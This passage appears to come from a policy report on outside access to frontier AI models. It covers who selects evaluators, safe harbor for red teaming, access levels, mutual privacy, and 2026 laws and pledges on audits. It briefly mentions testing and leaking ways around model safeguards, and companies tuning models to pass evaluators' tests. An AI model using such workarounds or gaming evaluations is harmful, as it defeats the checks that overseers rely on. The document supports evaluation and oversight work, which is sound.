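Harrington and Vermeulen's report, supported by the Mozilla Foundation, drew on interviews and public documents to examine how six AI companies gave researchers access in 2024. It described the companies as gatekeepers who could favour research that suited their priorities or posed less of a commercial threat. OpenAI, for instance, acknowledged that the outsiders who tested GPT-4 before release were disproportionately English-speaking academics from the United States, Canada and Britain, and it later set out to recruit more widely. Other researchers had a "strong impression" that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into its programmes. Because the selection process wasn't transparent, applicants had little evidence beyond such impressions.

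Harrington and Vermeulen recommend that an independent body choose the researchers, including those who test unreleased models. It could also grant subsidized use and approve access to internal data. A publicly funded institute could do this, or companies could jointly pay for a new organization to do it.

How much this would change depends on whether a company can overrule the body. In one proposal, by Liang and colleagues (2022), a review board recommends projects, but the company can still approve, reject or defer each one. The company could therefore reject a critic it dislikes, although it might be embarrassed if the board published its recommendations. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, large online platforms can refuse an approved researcher's request for data only if they don't have the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information.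 In a third design, several organizations each get a key to the model and share it with researchers they trust, taking responsibility for any misuse.

The report is about researchers working for non-profit or public-interest purposes, so a blogger with a sponsor might not qualify. But a similar body could choose product reviewers by publishing its criteria, accepting applications and drawing lots among those who qualify. In the earlier example of 20 honest reviewers, five drawn by lot would average 5.5 in the long run, rather than 9.2. The average from a single draw could easily be off by a point or so, since its standard deviation is about 1.1, but drawing ten reviewers would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.7.

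A lottery would also remove most of the motive to soften a review, because the company couldn't withhold the next invitation. It is the only arrangement in the table that does this while still giving product reviewers early access.

A company that wants to keep choosing some of its early reviewers could pick half of them and draw the rest by lottery. If the reviewers it picked were consistently more favorable than the others over several launches, the difference would give outsiders a direct estimate of the selection effect in AI reviews, which they lack today.

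The danger is that AI companies or governments capture the intermediary. An organization that depends on AI companies for money may avoid choosing people who annoy them. Public money doesn't guarantee independence from governments either, as Britain's AI Security Institute found when the White House held up its access to new models. Few people have the expertise to choose safety researchers, and many of them have probably worked with the companies or hope to. A lottery also helps with this, because officials who only decide who is qualified have less room for favouritism.

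An intermediary would also add delay. Companies' own programmes already had backlogs in 2024, partly because they assigned few people to selection. Launch dates are secret and often move, so an intermediary would be too slow if it started taking applications only after a company contacted it. It would need to approve a pool of reviewers in advance, and even then more people would know that a launch was coming.

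An intermediary can't guarantee that its reviewers get the right model, either. Harrington and Vermeulen warn that a company might supply a slightly different version through a special research service, and they advise anyone studying a released model to use the ordinary public product. Voluntary cooperation may also fail. At the time of the report, the British institute could not get some models before release, despite companies' commitments. The report concluded that governments might have to require access by law.

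### Protecting people who test without an invitation

Once a model is on sale, critics can test it without an invitation, though they still need an account. Testing safeguards often means asking the model for things that the company's terms forbid, and the company may respond by closing the account. Harrington and Vermeulen found that few companies had an adequate appeals process. The companies' existing promises to people who report flaws might also be too narrow to stop fear of legal trouble from discouraging research.

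*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies explicitly protect good-faith safety research from legal action and commit to restoring researchers' accounts after a mistaken suspension. A researcher could register a profile and a research plan in advance, and if the company's systems flagged the account, staff would compare its activity with the plan. Harrington and Vermeulen, who draw heavily on the paper, add that independent reviewers should decide appeals within a guaranteed time, and that prosecutors could publish their own policies on good-faith research.

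This would let a company's harshest critics keep working even if the company would never invite them. It is also the best answer to the worry that a company will choose only friendly evaluators, at least for faults that show up in the public product. It wouldn't help anyone publish on launch day or examine a company's internal monitoring, and unpaid researchers would still have to cover their costs.

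The main risk is that hackers will pose as researchers. Requiring researchers to register their tests makes this harder, but it also lets the company see what its critics are looking for. A company that learns someone plans to test its model's medical advice might improve that advice before the results appear. That would be good for users, but it might make the model look more reliable than it is on subjects nobody registered to test.

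### What safety evaluators need

Charnock and colleagues divide an evaluator's access into access to the model, information about it, and time. Model access has three levels. With black-box access, evaluators ask questions and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals and the ability to fine-tune the model, or train it further, on the evaluator's own data. With white-box access, evaluators can examine the internals fully and change them.

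The difference matters most for rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator with black-box access who asks 100 times has a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of never seeing it. Grey-box access can include the probabilities the model assigns to each next token, which the evaluator can use to calculate how likely that answer is without having to observe it.

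The paper combines depth of access with information to describe three levels.

- The lowest level pairs black-box access with minimal information, such as the system prompt and a list of safety measures. It might suit a minor update.
- The middle level pairs grey-box access with details such as how the company ran its own evaluations, and might suit a model that is much more capable than the last one.
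- The highest level adds white-box access and the company's full internal reports. It might suit a model whose release depends on the evaluators' results.

These levels describe access but don't require it. The closest thing to a required minimum is AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, which sets out "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. One condition is that evaluators have enough technical access to assess whatever they are testing. Charnock and colleagues point out that the standard doesn't specify when each kind of access is necessary, so a company and an evaluator could both cite it and still disagree about what access the evaluator should get.

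Evaluators need both useful access and enough time to use it. An evaluator with a week can't read hundreds of pages of internal results, let alone design new tests around them. But a longer evaluation can delay a launch, or its results may describe an outdated version of the model. Access to token probabilities can save some time because evaluators need fewer attempts to get a precise result.

Deeper access carries security risks. Evaluators can sometimes work out details of a model's design from its token probabilities, and a careless evaluator could leak a way around the model's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with techniques from other industries, such as temporary accounts, logs of everything an evaluator opens, and supervised rooms for reading sensitive documents. If evaluators work through a restricted interface, the model itself also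 stays on the company's servers.

Such precautions take staff time on both sides. A large consulting firm like Accenture can provide security screening and a dedicated team more easily than a non-profit with ten researchers. A standard that demanded too much could shut out small evaluators and leave the work to a few big firms that also sell other services to AI companies. Charnock and colleagues suggest that each company appoint one person to coordinate evaluations. They also suggest that common standards would save both sides from negotiating everything from scratch, which would help small evaluators most because they have the fewest lawyers.

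The paper's three aspects of access don't include who picks the evaluator or who controls the report. An evaluator could have the highest level of access for two months and still need the company's permission to publish.

### Secrets on both sides

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that current methods for secure testing mostly protect the company's private information and neglect the evaluator's. In their definition, there is a privacy problem if what the model's owner wants to keep private, Pₘ, overlaps with what the evaluator needs to know, Rₑ (Pₘ ∩ Rₑ ≠ ∅). There is another if the evaluator's private information, Pₑ, overlaps with what the owner needs to know, Rₘ. If both pairs overlap, the two sides have a mutual privacy problem.

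An evaluator may need to know what data a company trained its model on, which the company wants to hide from competitors. The company may want to see the evaluator's questions so it can check a damaging result, but it could then train its next model on them. Even knowing how an evaluator scores answers can help a company train a model to do well on the test without becoming safer.

This is hard to prevent when the model runs on the company's own servers, because the company could record every question. Bucknall and colleagues say this is why ARC Prize tested o3 only on its "semi-private" puzzles and held back a more secret set. They discuss cryptography and special hardware as possible solutions, but a simpler precaution is a contract that forbids the company from keeping the questions or training on them. Anthropic's terms for Fable 5 had no such ban.

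Ordinary reviewers face a milder version of the same problem. If a company can read a reviewer's conversations with its model, it may learn about a complaint before publication and prepare a reply, or fix the specific example the reviewer plans to show.

The paper's simplest idea, and its most useful for product reviews, is that a company could give each version of a model an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about how the model was built. Evaluators would name the version they tested, and anyone could compare it with the one on sale. If OpenAI had done this for GPT-6.2, readers could have seen on launch day whether the harsh reviews were based on the released model. Outsiders would still need some assurance that the company gave every changed version a new identifier, but they could check an identifier much more easily than a promise that the changes didn't matter.

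Other evidence has to be kept from the public but can be shown to selected reviewers. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Authors would have to list each safety claim with the evidence needed to check it, and publish that evidence unless doing so would be dangerous. In that case, a confidential panel or approved auditors would examine the evidence, and the authors would publish a summary, their reasons for each redaction and a statement of what the reviewers had covered.

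If the authors couldn't show the evidence for a claim even in confidence, they could still mention the claim, but not use it to conclude that a model was safe enough to release. This would discourage them from exaggerating the need for secrecy, because they would lose their strongest conclusions. The panel could also decide that they should have published something they had marked as sensitive.

METR's heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic would have been a good candidate for confidential review. A second group of experts could have read the redacted evidence and reported whether they agreed with METR.

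But the proposal by Vishwarupe and colleagues covers conference papers and doesn't try to regulate releases, while most safety claims at a launch appear in the company's system card. Peer review also usually takes months, so a panel working at that pace would be useless to someone writing about a model on its first day. It could still correct the record afterward, as long as its members were independent of the companies whose secrets they read.

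### What the law requires

Governments, companies and evaluators have written many rules about outside evaluation, but few of them are binding.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | What it provides on outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State law | Transparency and reporting duties, but no required independent audit |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | State law, with audits from 2028 | A yearly independent audit |
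| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is law | "Appropriate" access, with at least 20 business days for most evaluations |
| AEF-1 | Voluntary standard | Minimum operating conditions |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | An outside auditor, hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Dario Amodei's November plan | One chief executive's proposal | Laws requiring outside testing and evaluators inside companies |
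| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Government evaluators inside companies |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Approval before release, using independent verification organizations |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Independent verification organizations, but no binding federal safety standards |

California, New York and Illinois all impose transparency, safety and reporting duties on large AI developers. Only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The California and Illinois laws apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must report a serious safety incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in Illinois.

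From 2028, each large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. DLA Piper (2026) explains that the auditor must receive all necessary materials but follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to state officials. The penalty for skipping the audit is up to $1 million, rising to up to $3 million for each later violation.

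The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law, which includes following its own safety plan. A company with an unambitious plan could therefore pass easily. A yearly audit also can't keep up with releases. OpenAI released at least four GPT models between April and November 2026, and an auditor might not report on some of them until customers had switched to newer models.

Illinois also requires a developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment when it deploys a new model, or before, and to describe how far outside evaluators were involved. This could help launch-day commentators more than the audit, because they could see immediately whether the company had sought any outside opinion. The law also lets the state divide the cost of administering it among the large developers. A similar levy could pay for an independent intermediary without letting any one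 company threaten to withdraw its money.

The EU's AI Act obliges companies to evaluate models that could pose systemic risks, and companies can follow the code of practice to show that they comply. Charnock and colleagues complain that the code calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what this means in practice. The code is clearer about how long testing should last, but companies don't always provide as much time as it recommends, as the testing periods listed earlier show.

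### Pledges

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) had signed. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. Each company promised internal controls, an independent auditor to assess whether the controls worked, and a board committee to consider the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

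In December the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. None of the new deadlines covers publishing an auditor's findings.

The auditors' job is also unclear. Under the accord they assess a company's controls, but in a December statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said they would "monitor model safety". An auditor could confirm that a company had followed its procedures and still know little about how its newest model behaves.

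Critics wanted more than a pledge even before the companies signed. In a letter to Senate leaders that September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and other organizations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked for mandatory, independent audits. They argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as the companies allow. METR has written reports that companies could cut or veto, which suggests that the critics were right about the risk.

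### Bills that would put evaluators inside companies

Three proposals in Congress would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) considers the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Under the act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. It is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

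The SAFE AI Act would keep companies from choosing their own evaluators, which most of the other rules don't do. Officials would send the evaluators, as they send bank examiners. Under an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, the government would license auditing organizations but developers would hire them, as DLA Piper explains. Licensing can keep out incompetent auditors, but a developer could still look for the most lenient licensed one. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills also rely on outside organizations instead of government testers.

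Government evaluators may be no freer to publish than METR. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had finalized its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but not released it. If officials won't publish even their rules for testing, commentators can't count on seeing the results. Officials may also come under pressure to help an American company compete, or to punish one whose chief executive has criticized the president. A law that had government and independent evaluators work side by side, each with the right to publish its own report, would make either kind of pressure easier to notice.

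All of these rules concern safety or compliance. A company could follow every one of them, host government evaluators, and still give early access only to the product reviewers who most liked its last model.

It would probably be a mistake for the law to go further and let officials decide who gets to review a model for the public. They could play favourites, as the FDA did with its e-cigarette briefing. A lottery run by reviewers themselves, or by a press association, would avoid that danger. Companies would have to agree to it, but they might, because praise from reviewers they didn't choose would be more persuasive in an advertisement.
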